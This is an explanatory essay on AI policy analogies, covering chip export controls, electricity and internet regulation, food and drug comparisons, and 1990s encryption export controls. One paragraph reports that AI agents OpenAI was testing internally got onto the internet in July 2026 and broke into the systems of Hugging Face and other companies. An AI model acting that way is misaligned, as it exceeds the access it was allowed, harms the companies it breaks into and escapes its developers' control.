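Patel told Huang that Mythos had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system designed with security as its priority, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and says it helped Firefox fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Abilities like these spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

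The Firefox repairs also show how much such a model differs from a bomb. A defender can use a model like Mythos to find and fix the flaw that an attacker would have used, whereas a second bomb does nothing to protect a city from the first. So far ordinary people have not noticed much harm. According to the same Epoch AI page, American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, another of its advanced models. That is reassuring about fraud and stolen accounts, but less relevant to Patel's fear of a government breaking into American systems, because a survey of households would miss most of that.

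ChinaTalk takes the danger of hacking seriously but sees limits to it. Chinese hackers have already got into American power grids, water utilities and ports, but defenders can disconnect important networks, and an advantage in software does not last long. It remarks that no future version of Mythos could keep the Strait of Hormuz open. It thinks AI has had more effect on military targeting and logistics, and credits it with a large part in the American air campaign over Iran. These uses are more directly connected to people's deaths than hacking is, though they still depend on aircraft and bombs that somebody has to build.

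Huang says that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, much as the Pentagon avoids China's. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry have bought servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips, and ChinaTalk mentions researchers who found the Chinese army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware. These purchases set the chips well apart from household goods, though they don't put them in the same class as nuclear weapons.

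### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

Nvidia and Anthropic would each profit if their side won. Smith puts Nvidia's profits at up to $120 billion a year, most of it from AI chips, and China was once a large market for them. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are the only companies in the Western industry that gain commercially from selling such chips to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and accuses them of using fraudulent accounts to copy what its models can do. Those developers would be weaker competitors if they had fewer chips. Anthropic might also find chips easier to buy, since Patel says every American AI laboratory is short of compute. Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrificed a whole market "for the benefit of one company".

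Huang's and Amodei's interests don't refute their arguments. Anyone can examine the reasoning in Huang's reply about electricity or Amodei's joke about Boeing without trusting the speaker. Interests matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something, or when the speaker has chosen which facts to mention. Then it makes sense to look for a second source and to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. Huang's admission that a sale would give China more compute is one such statement. Amodei's attack on the H200 sale may be another, since Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips and had recently announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

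Huang and Anthropic's paper use different measures of China's own chip production. When Patel asked how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading maker, had shipped, Huang counted chips. He said "millions", and added that this was far more than Anthropic has. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that counts computing power and puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Both figures could be right, because Huawei's chips are slower and Nvidia sells a great many of its own.

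## What electricity and the internet are said to show about regulating AI

Jensen Huang compared AI to electricity to defend selling chips abroad. The same comparison is also used to argue against regulating AI models at home. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses. Its safety depends on how it is used, since it powers both incubators and electric chairs, so governments make rules for what people do with it. If AI is similar, the argument goes, governments should make rules for its use in hospitals, banks and cars, and leave the models alone.

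### Motors, blenders and bombs

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, has called AI "the new electricity" since at least 2017. Matthijs Maas, in *AI is Like…*, groups the phrase with comparisons to fire and the internal combustion engine. The phrase doesn't imply any particular policy by itself, but Ng made a policy recommendation in 2024 in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter opposing California bill SB 1047.

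The bill would have required safety assessments of large models and a way to shut them down. In the version Ng criticized, a developer might also have been liable if someone used its model to do great harm, such as $500 million in damage. Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into blenders, dialysis machines, electric cars or guided bombs. He argued that if motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. Ng concluded that the law should govern applications, meaning products built for a particular purpose, rather than the technology inside them. It could ban some applications, such as certain munitions.

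The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, though he supported its aims (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). One of his objections was similar to Ng's. He said the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

Ng's motor analogy is a good argument against holding developers liable for whatever their customers do. It applies less to the safety assessments, which a developer could carry out without being liable for every misuse. The bill was also narrower than the analogy suggests. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that it placed duties only on developers who trained models with very large and costly amounts of computing. The final threshold was 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and training Grok 4 took about five times that many operations.

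The comparison works because a motor adds so little to a bomb. The explosive does the damage, and governments already control explosives, so they can stop the bomb without regulating motor makers. But governments do control parts that matter more. The centrifuges that enrich uranium spin on electric motors, whose speed is set by devices called frequency converters. Exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group require export licences for converters above a certain performance, even though factories use them for ordinary machinery. The licence requirement depends partly on what the converter can do, regardless of what the buyer says it is for. The motor comparison therefore can't show how to regulate AI until someone finds out how much of the harm would come from the model itself.

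### How governments regulated electricity

Electricity is an odd example of a technology that governments left alone. Fire was the first problem, and insurance companies, which paid for the damage, began writing wiring rules in the early 1880s. In 1897 a single National Electrical Code replaced their rival versions, and states and cities later made it law. In 1894 William Merrill, whom insurers had sent to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests appliances and their parts, including motors.

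Monopoly was another problem. Running two sets of wires down one street is wasteful, so each district tends to end up with a single company, which can then charge what it likes. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, proposed that states set the industry's prices and in return protect each company from competitors. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions this power in 1907, and most other states soon did the same. A company with a protected territory had to serve everyone in it who was willing to pay.

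Insull later built a pyramid of holding companies that owned utilities in many states, so no single commission could regulate them. The biggest holding companies went bankrupt in the Depression, and Insull fled to Europe to escape charges of larceny and embezzlement (Phenomenal World, 2026). Juries later acquitted him. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies and brought the industry under federal regulation.

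| What the rules apply to | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies | Price limits and a duty to serve | To restrain monopolies |
| Wiring in buildings | National Electrical Code | To prevent fires and shocks |
| Appliances and their parts | Laboratory testing | To prevent fires and shocks |
| Particular uses | Approval of dialysis machines | To protect patients |
| Exports | Federal permit, since 1935 | To keep enough power at home |

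The export permit is the closest parallel in this history to a chip control, but the two are not very similar. By law, the government must grant the permit unless the sale would leave Americans short of power or interfere with the grid. Congress wasn't trying to keep electricity from a rival, so the history is of little use in deciding whether to keep AI from a rival.

The history supports only part of Ng's argument about domestic regulation. Nobody held the power company liable when a burglar used an electric drill, which fits his objection to liability for misuse. But his claim that safety is a property of applications and not of technologies is false even for motors. A badly made motor can catch fire in any machine, and engineers can find the fault before anyone decides what the motor will drive. By the same reasoning, a law could require developers to look for faults in their models without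 making them responsible for everything their customers do.

### Slow factories and quick attackers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most careful argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change the economy over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

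Narayanan and Kapoor draw partly on the economist Paul David's history of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers have to reorganise their work around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

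They think that the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from its use, so they want regulators to focus on use, with exceptions such as requiring developers to be open about their models. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences to build or release models, and bans on open weights. If everyone relies on a few permitted models, they warn, one flaw can affect everyone, as when worms spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. They prefer resilience, preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

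Narayanan and Kapoor also think that requiring a licence to develop AI may be illegitimate, because a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. States can justify licensing electricians with a long record of fires, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a comparable record from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Their argument has a related weakness under the fourth test, which requires evidence that the mechanism is at work in AI. They instead assume that the old patterns will hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They have some evidence of the mechanism in the economy, such as the figure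 for working hours. But the mechanism is missing for deliberate misuse, because a criminal does not need to reorganize a factory to use AI, as manufacturers did to benefit from electricity.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs, but thought the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary regulation. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares, and that it never depended on slow adoption. They now call the American chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. But they doubt that the controls can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for more than a few months, because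 open-weight models follow so closely behind the best ones.

### AI as a public utility

Others who cite electricity are thinking of power companies rather than motors. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) proposes regulating AI models much as states regulate electricity supply. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's 2026 Democratic primary for the US Senate, went further and called for public ownership of AI firms. A spokesperson for Mallory McMorrow, one of his opponents, replied that treating AI like a utility could make a fast-moving product harder to regulate, according to The Manchester Mirror's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (2026).

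States set electricity prices because the cost of wires kept competitors out. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes a similar problem in AI, where a few companies dominate parts of the supply chain because of the technology itself. The comparison is strongest for chips, most of which come from Nvidia. It is weaker for models, because several companies sell hosted access and customers can often switch between them within days, which electricity customers could not do in 1907.

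The duty to serve raises a different difficulty, because a power company has to supply anyone who pays, whatever they use the electricity for. Jacobin's article opens with a warning from OpenAI that its models might soon help novices create biological threats, and a developer worried about that needs to be able to turn some customers away. A utility commission could hold down prices or stop a developer from cutting off a competitor, but lawmakers who wanted to prevent biological weapons would need a separate rule or a large exception to the duty to serve.

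Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, accepts the comparison but sees AI companies as new in one respect, their reach across national borders. Insull's holding companies caused the same problem on a smaller scale by operating across state lines. Congress could solve it because federal law applied in every state involved, but no government has that authority over the whole world.

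### Two lessons from the early internet

For people who want few rules, the internet is a better precedent than electricity because the American government deliberately regulated it lightly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects website operators from liability for illegal material that other people post. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said that the private sector should lead and that any necessary law should be minimal, predictable and simple. American companies went on to dominate search, online shopping and social media in much of the world. Senator Ted Cruz, opening a Senate hearing on AI in May 2025, presented the approach of Congress and President Clinton as a model.

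The cause of this growth is uncertain. The United States also had more venture capital than any other country, a huge single market and many of the leading computer scientists. The European Union gave websites a similar, though more conditional, protection in 2000, but no European company grew as large as Google. So light rules may have helped, but they can't have been enough on their own.

Government was involved in the early internet too. Section 230 was part of a much larger law, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also required local telephone monopolies to open their networks to competitors. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* draws nearly the opposite lesson from that act, stressing the importance of an expert agency. In 2000 Congress made electronic signatures legally valid, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this helped online trade by building trust. The government also restricted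 exports of encryption software for much of the 1990s.

Section 230 doesn't work as a model for AI law because it protects websites from liability for material that somebody else wrote, and the victim can still sue that person. A chatbot composes its own answers. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's view that a chatbot's maker would probably be immune if courts treated the chatbot as a kind of search engine. But Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who helps to create unlawful content, and a court could easily decide that a chatbot's maker does so.

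Kapoor and Narayanan use the internet to show how people coped with new dangers. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, making browsers and operating systems safer, and getting better at issuing fixes. These measures were the remedy, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outdone human experts for years, and although anyone could download them, they became mainly a tool for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

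They also recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law Congress eventually passed punished only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. It restricted a use of the information rather than the information itself, as Ng would recommend.

Others conclude from the same decades that the government waited too long. Thayer, in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, warns that without early rules the country will have to accept whatever structure emerges, as it did with social media. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow the programmers' idea of technical debt, the extra work that hasty shortcuts in software create later. They argue that Congress never dealt with the problems of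 search engines, app stores and cloud computing, and that AI companies now build on all three.

Two explanations of why rules for social media came late support different policies for AI. One is that a few companies had become too powerful by the time politicians noticed, which suggests enforcing competition law early for AI. The other comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare social media with transport. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a plane crash, and the airline's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and to whom. If that uncertainty is why regulators were slow, they would have had even less evidence ten years earlier, and the lesson for AI is to start gathering evidence now.

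The first explanation only partly applies to AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, which protects the network from rivals, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. Still, Ramzanali and Lenhart are right that a company with its own search engine or app store can give its own AI an advantage. The second explanation probably applies to some uses of AI more than others. A crash involving a self-driving car leaves plenty of evidence, but a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager may be as hard to trace as a social network's.

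### Sandwiches and medicines

People who want stricter rules compare AI with food. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from the summer of 2026, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. A health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He offers instead to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds and an AI that can make biological weapons for terrorists, and the inspector concedes that this is legal. Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the owner of a taco cart in New York needs a licence, a food safety course and a Health Department inspection. Dent (2026) reports that Microsoft's president has made the comparison with a carton of milk.

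Tegmark exaggerates the freedom that AI companies enjoy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that products capable of mass destruction are already illegal and that AI companies are asking for special treatment, including immunity from the laws against collusion. But Tegmark's main point still holds, because an inspector can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill, while no federal statute requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

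Customers can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, so an inspector looks on their behalf. May Donoghue's claim over the ginger beer rested on a similar reason, which also applies to people who use a hosted model. The comparison is weaker when it comes to knowing what to look for. An inspector can easily recognise rats, but tests of AI can mislead the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals.

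Medicines are a better comparison, because regulators approve them without fully understanding how they work. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI also named medicine as a model, along with aviation. Tegmark cites thalidomide, which caused babies to be born without arms or legs, and says that regulating the industry solved the problem. The history supports his case better than his summary does, because American regulation was in place before the harm occurred. Since 1938, American law had required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide until the company supplied better evidence. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with damaged limbs, but very few in the United States.

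Drug approval is only partly comparable, however. The agency approves a drug for a stated condition, such as high blood pressure, and the trials test whether the benefits for those patients outweigh the harm. A general-purpose model has no equivalent stated use, so a developer might show that its model can safely summarise medical records, but not that it is safe for everything a customer might ask. Although drug regulation looks like the opposite of Ng's proposal, it is therefore partly regulation by use.

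Opponents of licensing use a less flattering comparison. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser on AI, said that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His reply also applies to the sandwich shop comparison, because the number of rules a business faces doesn't show whether any of them would make an AI model safer.

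### Danger in the use or in the capability

Ng and Tegmark both accept some rules. Ng would let governments ban certain bombs, and Tegmark would let companies sell models that had passed inspection. They disagree about whether the rules should apply to the model or to what people do with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the same division among researchers. Some think preventing harm is most efficient while a developer is building the model. Others think this would prevent little harm and hinder useful products.

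Narayanan and Kapoor argue for rules on how AI is used, giving the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. The criminal still has to choose the victims, gather their personal details and use the stolen passwords, so the model contributes as little to the crime as the motor does to the bomb. Email filters and browsers can interrupt the attack without changes to the model.

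Other tasks leave the criminal less to do. A model that finds an unknown flaw in an operating system and writes a program to exploit it has supplied most of the attack, which makes it more like the explosive than the motor.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other companies. There was no product to regulate yet, so rules for AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied. Maas had pointed out that treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasoned that organisations would test a system in minor tasks before trusting it with anything important, and would shut down one that behaved badly, but OpenAI's agents did harm while they were still being tested.

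A defender of Ng could fairly reply that running a test is a use of AI, and that the law already forbids breaking into computers. But then regulating use includes regulating what developers do inside their own laboratories, which SB 1047 also tried to do.

Rules on use can therefore do more when an attacker still has a lot to do after getting help from the model. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. But breaking into a hospital's network may take only a software flaw and an internet connection, and if the hospital hasn't fixed the flaw, there may be nothing left to stop the attack. The case for controlling the model itself is stronger there, at least until the hospital installs the fix.

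Even then, controlling the model would also take it away from the people who defend the hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licences for models, but they accept that voluntary evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. Tegmark also wants models examined before release. They still disagree about whether the examiner should be able to forbid the release.

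## The encryption export controls of the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, anyone who wanted to send strong encryption software out of the United States, or post it where foreigners could download it, needed a government licence and usually couldn't get one. The government dropped most of these restrictions in January 2000. By then, a strong encryption program had been circulating around the world for more than seven years, and no appeals court had struck the controls down in a ruling that lasted. People who expect controls on AI to fail often leave out that delay and overstate the court rulings when they cite this history, saying that software crosses borders, the courts ruled that code is speech, and the government gave up.

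### Keys and guesses

Encryption turns a readable message into a scrambled one. Most systems use an algorithm, which can be public, and a secret key, which works like a password. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try every possible key until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. At a million guesses a second, the two lengths that mattered most in the 1990s compare as follows:

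- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² keys, which take 1.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 13 days
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys, which take 7.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,300 years

An eavesdropper who tries every possible key will, on average, find the right one halfway through. For much of the 1990s, the longest keys that American companies could easily export were 40 bits. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys.

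A million guesses a second was realistic for a group of volunteers in 1995, but such groups soon became faster. The table uses figures from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey of public code-breaking contests. Some searchers found the key early by luck, so the last column gives the time each would have needed to try every key.

| Contest began | Key | Guesses per second | Time taken | Time for every key |
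|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40 bits | 850,000 | 8 days | 15 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 28 million | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | 4.8 billion | About 90 days | 174 days |
| January 1998 | 56 bits | 19 billion | 39 days | 44 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 89 billion | 56 hours | 9 days |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | 199 billion | 22 hours | 4 days |

Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, broke the 40-bit key in January 1997 with about 250 idle university computers. Thousands of volunteers, linked over the internet, won the first two 56-bit contests. The July 1998 winner was a single machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had built for less than $250,000. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), fewer than ten people worked on it, none of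 them full time. An ordinary PC controlled about 1,500 custom chips containing some 37,000 search circuits, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. The chips eliminated nearly all the wrong keys, and the PC checked the rest. Because a key search is easy to divide, doubling the spending roughly doubles the speed.

EFF built the machine to refute officials who had told Congress that such searches were impractical. In June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break a 64-bit message. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a DES key, so a machine that searched as fast as EFF's could try them all in less than seven years. Crowell may have been right about the Cray, but an eavesdropper would have bought custom chips instead. Experts had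 known this since at least 1977, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find a DES key every day.

Longer keys make this kind of attack impractical. EFF's machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. In IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), seven specialists advised companies to use keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

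### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

Until the 1970s, soldiers, diplomats and spies were the main users of serious encryption. American law put it on the Munitions List, along with tanks and fighter jets, and the State Department decided on export licences with the NSA's advice. A State Department official later explained the policy in a statement to a court, saying that if encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers would find it easier to hide information from the United States.

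The controls could serve this purpose without keeping encryption from everyone. The NSA could easily read the messages of any foreign bank or ministry that kept using a 40-bit product, so delaying stronger encryption by even a few years was useful. The policy could work even if foreigners were able to write their own encryption software, because most of them used whatever came with American products.

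Officials sometimes applied the law to research as well as products. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an NSA employee who unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers, including Hellman, could break the export laws. The university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead.

### PGP on the internet and on paper

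In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Volunteers in several countries helped write the second version, which appeared in 1992 with 128-bit keys.

The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, on the theory that posting the program amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason, so no jury considered the theory.

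By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The export controls covered disks but not printed books. In 1994 the State Department had let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook that included encryption programs, then refused to let him export a disk of the same programs. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version of PGP, corrected the errors and released an international edition. EFF took the same precaution, selling the plans for its code-breaking machine only on paper.

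The scanning project made the rule about disks look silly. It also shows how much work it took to obey the law, and few commercial software companies would have built a product that way.

### Weaker browsers for foreigners

Most people encountered the controls through their web browser. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, offered a domestic edition with 128-bit keys and an export edition with 40-bit keys. In an early version of the system, the export edition still created a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40. Netscape estimated that reading one such session would cost at least $10,000 in computing, but a student, Andrew Twyman, did it for $584.

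Lotus, another American company, reached a different compromise for the foreign edition of its office program Notes. It used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search only 2⁴⁰ possible keys, while everyone else had to search 2⁶⁴.

Many Americans used the weak browser too, because getting the strong one required filling in a form to show they were entitled to it. Goldberg (1997) wrote in his January announcement, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, that the restrictions often affected domestic users as well as foreign ones. He said that researchers already knew how to make strong encryption, but "the government just won't let us deploy it."

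### Four years of retreat

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study the question. Most members of its committee received security clearances and heard the government's secret evidence. Their 1996 report still concluded that the country would do best with "a judicious transition toward the broad use of cryptography," as quoted in EFF's FAQ. The committee wanted the government to relax the export controls gradually, not abolish them, and to start by making products with 56-bit DES, which EFF broke two years later, easy to export.

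In late 1996, President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which also licensed exports of fast computers. Encryption was no longer legally a munition, but the new rules were still strict. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The government had already tried to build such access into telephones with its Clipper chip. Most computer companies rejected the new offer, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*.

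In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration announced that it would allow exports of 56-bit products without that condition and let American firms sell stronger products to banks and some other users abroad. A year later it promised to allow nearly all other encryption exports. The new rule took effect on January 14, 2000, and let companies sell mass-market encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post publicly available source code after emailing the government a copy or its web address.

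Some restrictions remained, including a ban on exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and four other countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism. Companies also needed licences to sell some specialised products to foreign governments. The rule kept the general licence requirement but made large exceptions to it.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can turn back into the input. Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

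In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work on Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995, and that June officials said the paper was not restricted.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she struck down the State Department's licensing rules as they applied to encryption software. She struck down the Commerce Department's version in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

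On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. A rule that required a licence to publish source code was therefore a prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that American courts rarely allow. The rule had none of the usual safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay a decision indefinitely by referring the application to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

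Judge Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. It covered source code and left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. But she kept Judge Patel's whole order in place, including the parts that went beyond source code, because the regulations were too intertwined for the court to save some without rewriting the text. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought the majority had treated a tool as speech, since most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in reading it.

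The decision never took effect. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in a one-paragraph order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The law professor Michael Froomkin, who had welcomed the ruling as a major victory for free speech, then added a warning in *Statement on the Bernstein decision* (1999) that the ruling was "NOT law at this time."

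It never became law. The government issued its new rule before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rule was still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled for the government in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the rule threatened him in particular. A government lawyer had assured her that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Bernstein (2003) noted in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that Patel had not decided whether the rule was constitutional and that he could return to court if the government threatened to enforce it against him.

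The court record shows that Bernstein's case ended in a judgment for the government, but even specialists get this wrong. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. Rozenshtein correctly notes that other courts have cited the withdrawn opinion widely, even though it has no legal force.

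Peter Junger's case did produce a binding decision. Junger taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code, but that he needed a licence to export four of the five programs he had submitted, or any electronic copy of the chapter that included them. He lost in the district court.

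In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection, but it did not decide whether security did so in this case and sent it back for a judge to consider the new rule. The ruling meant that the government needs a good reason to restrict source code, but it did not strike down any export control. The case also did not involve files that nobody reads, such as model weights.

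### Why the government gave way

The retreat has at least five explanations. Anyone who reasons from this history must choose among them, because the third of the six tests for an analogy is to identify the mechanism that produced the outcome.

The best-known explanation for the controls' failure is that people could copy encryption software over the internet. This explains why the controls did not keep PGP from people who wanted it. But copying was nearly as easy in 1992 as in 1999, so it cannot by itself explain why the government relaxed the controls when it did. Copying also did little for the millions of people who never looked for an encryption program.

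American companies stressed that buyers could get equivalent products from other countries, a point known as foreign availability. A survey in December 1997 found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. An Australian programmer, Eric Young, wrote a free encryption library that developers everywhere could use, and another Australian program upgraded the export edition of Netscape to full strength. These products undermined the case for controls, because an American firm that was refused a licence often lost the sale while the buyer could still get an equivalent product elsewhere. However, a count of products does not show how many people used them. American companies still made the leading browsers and operating systems, which gave the controls most of their remaining effect.

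Commercial demand changed far more over the decade. In 1991 hardly anyone bought things online, but by 1999 shops, banks and their customers all wanted to send card numbers safely. Software companies lobbied hard, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the export controls on encryption. The bill never became law, but Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes how strong its support was. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe the January 2000 rule as the result of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, which the industry thought it had won.

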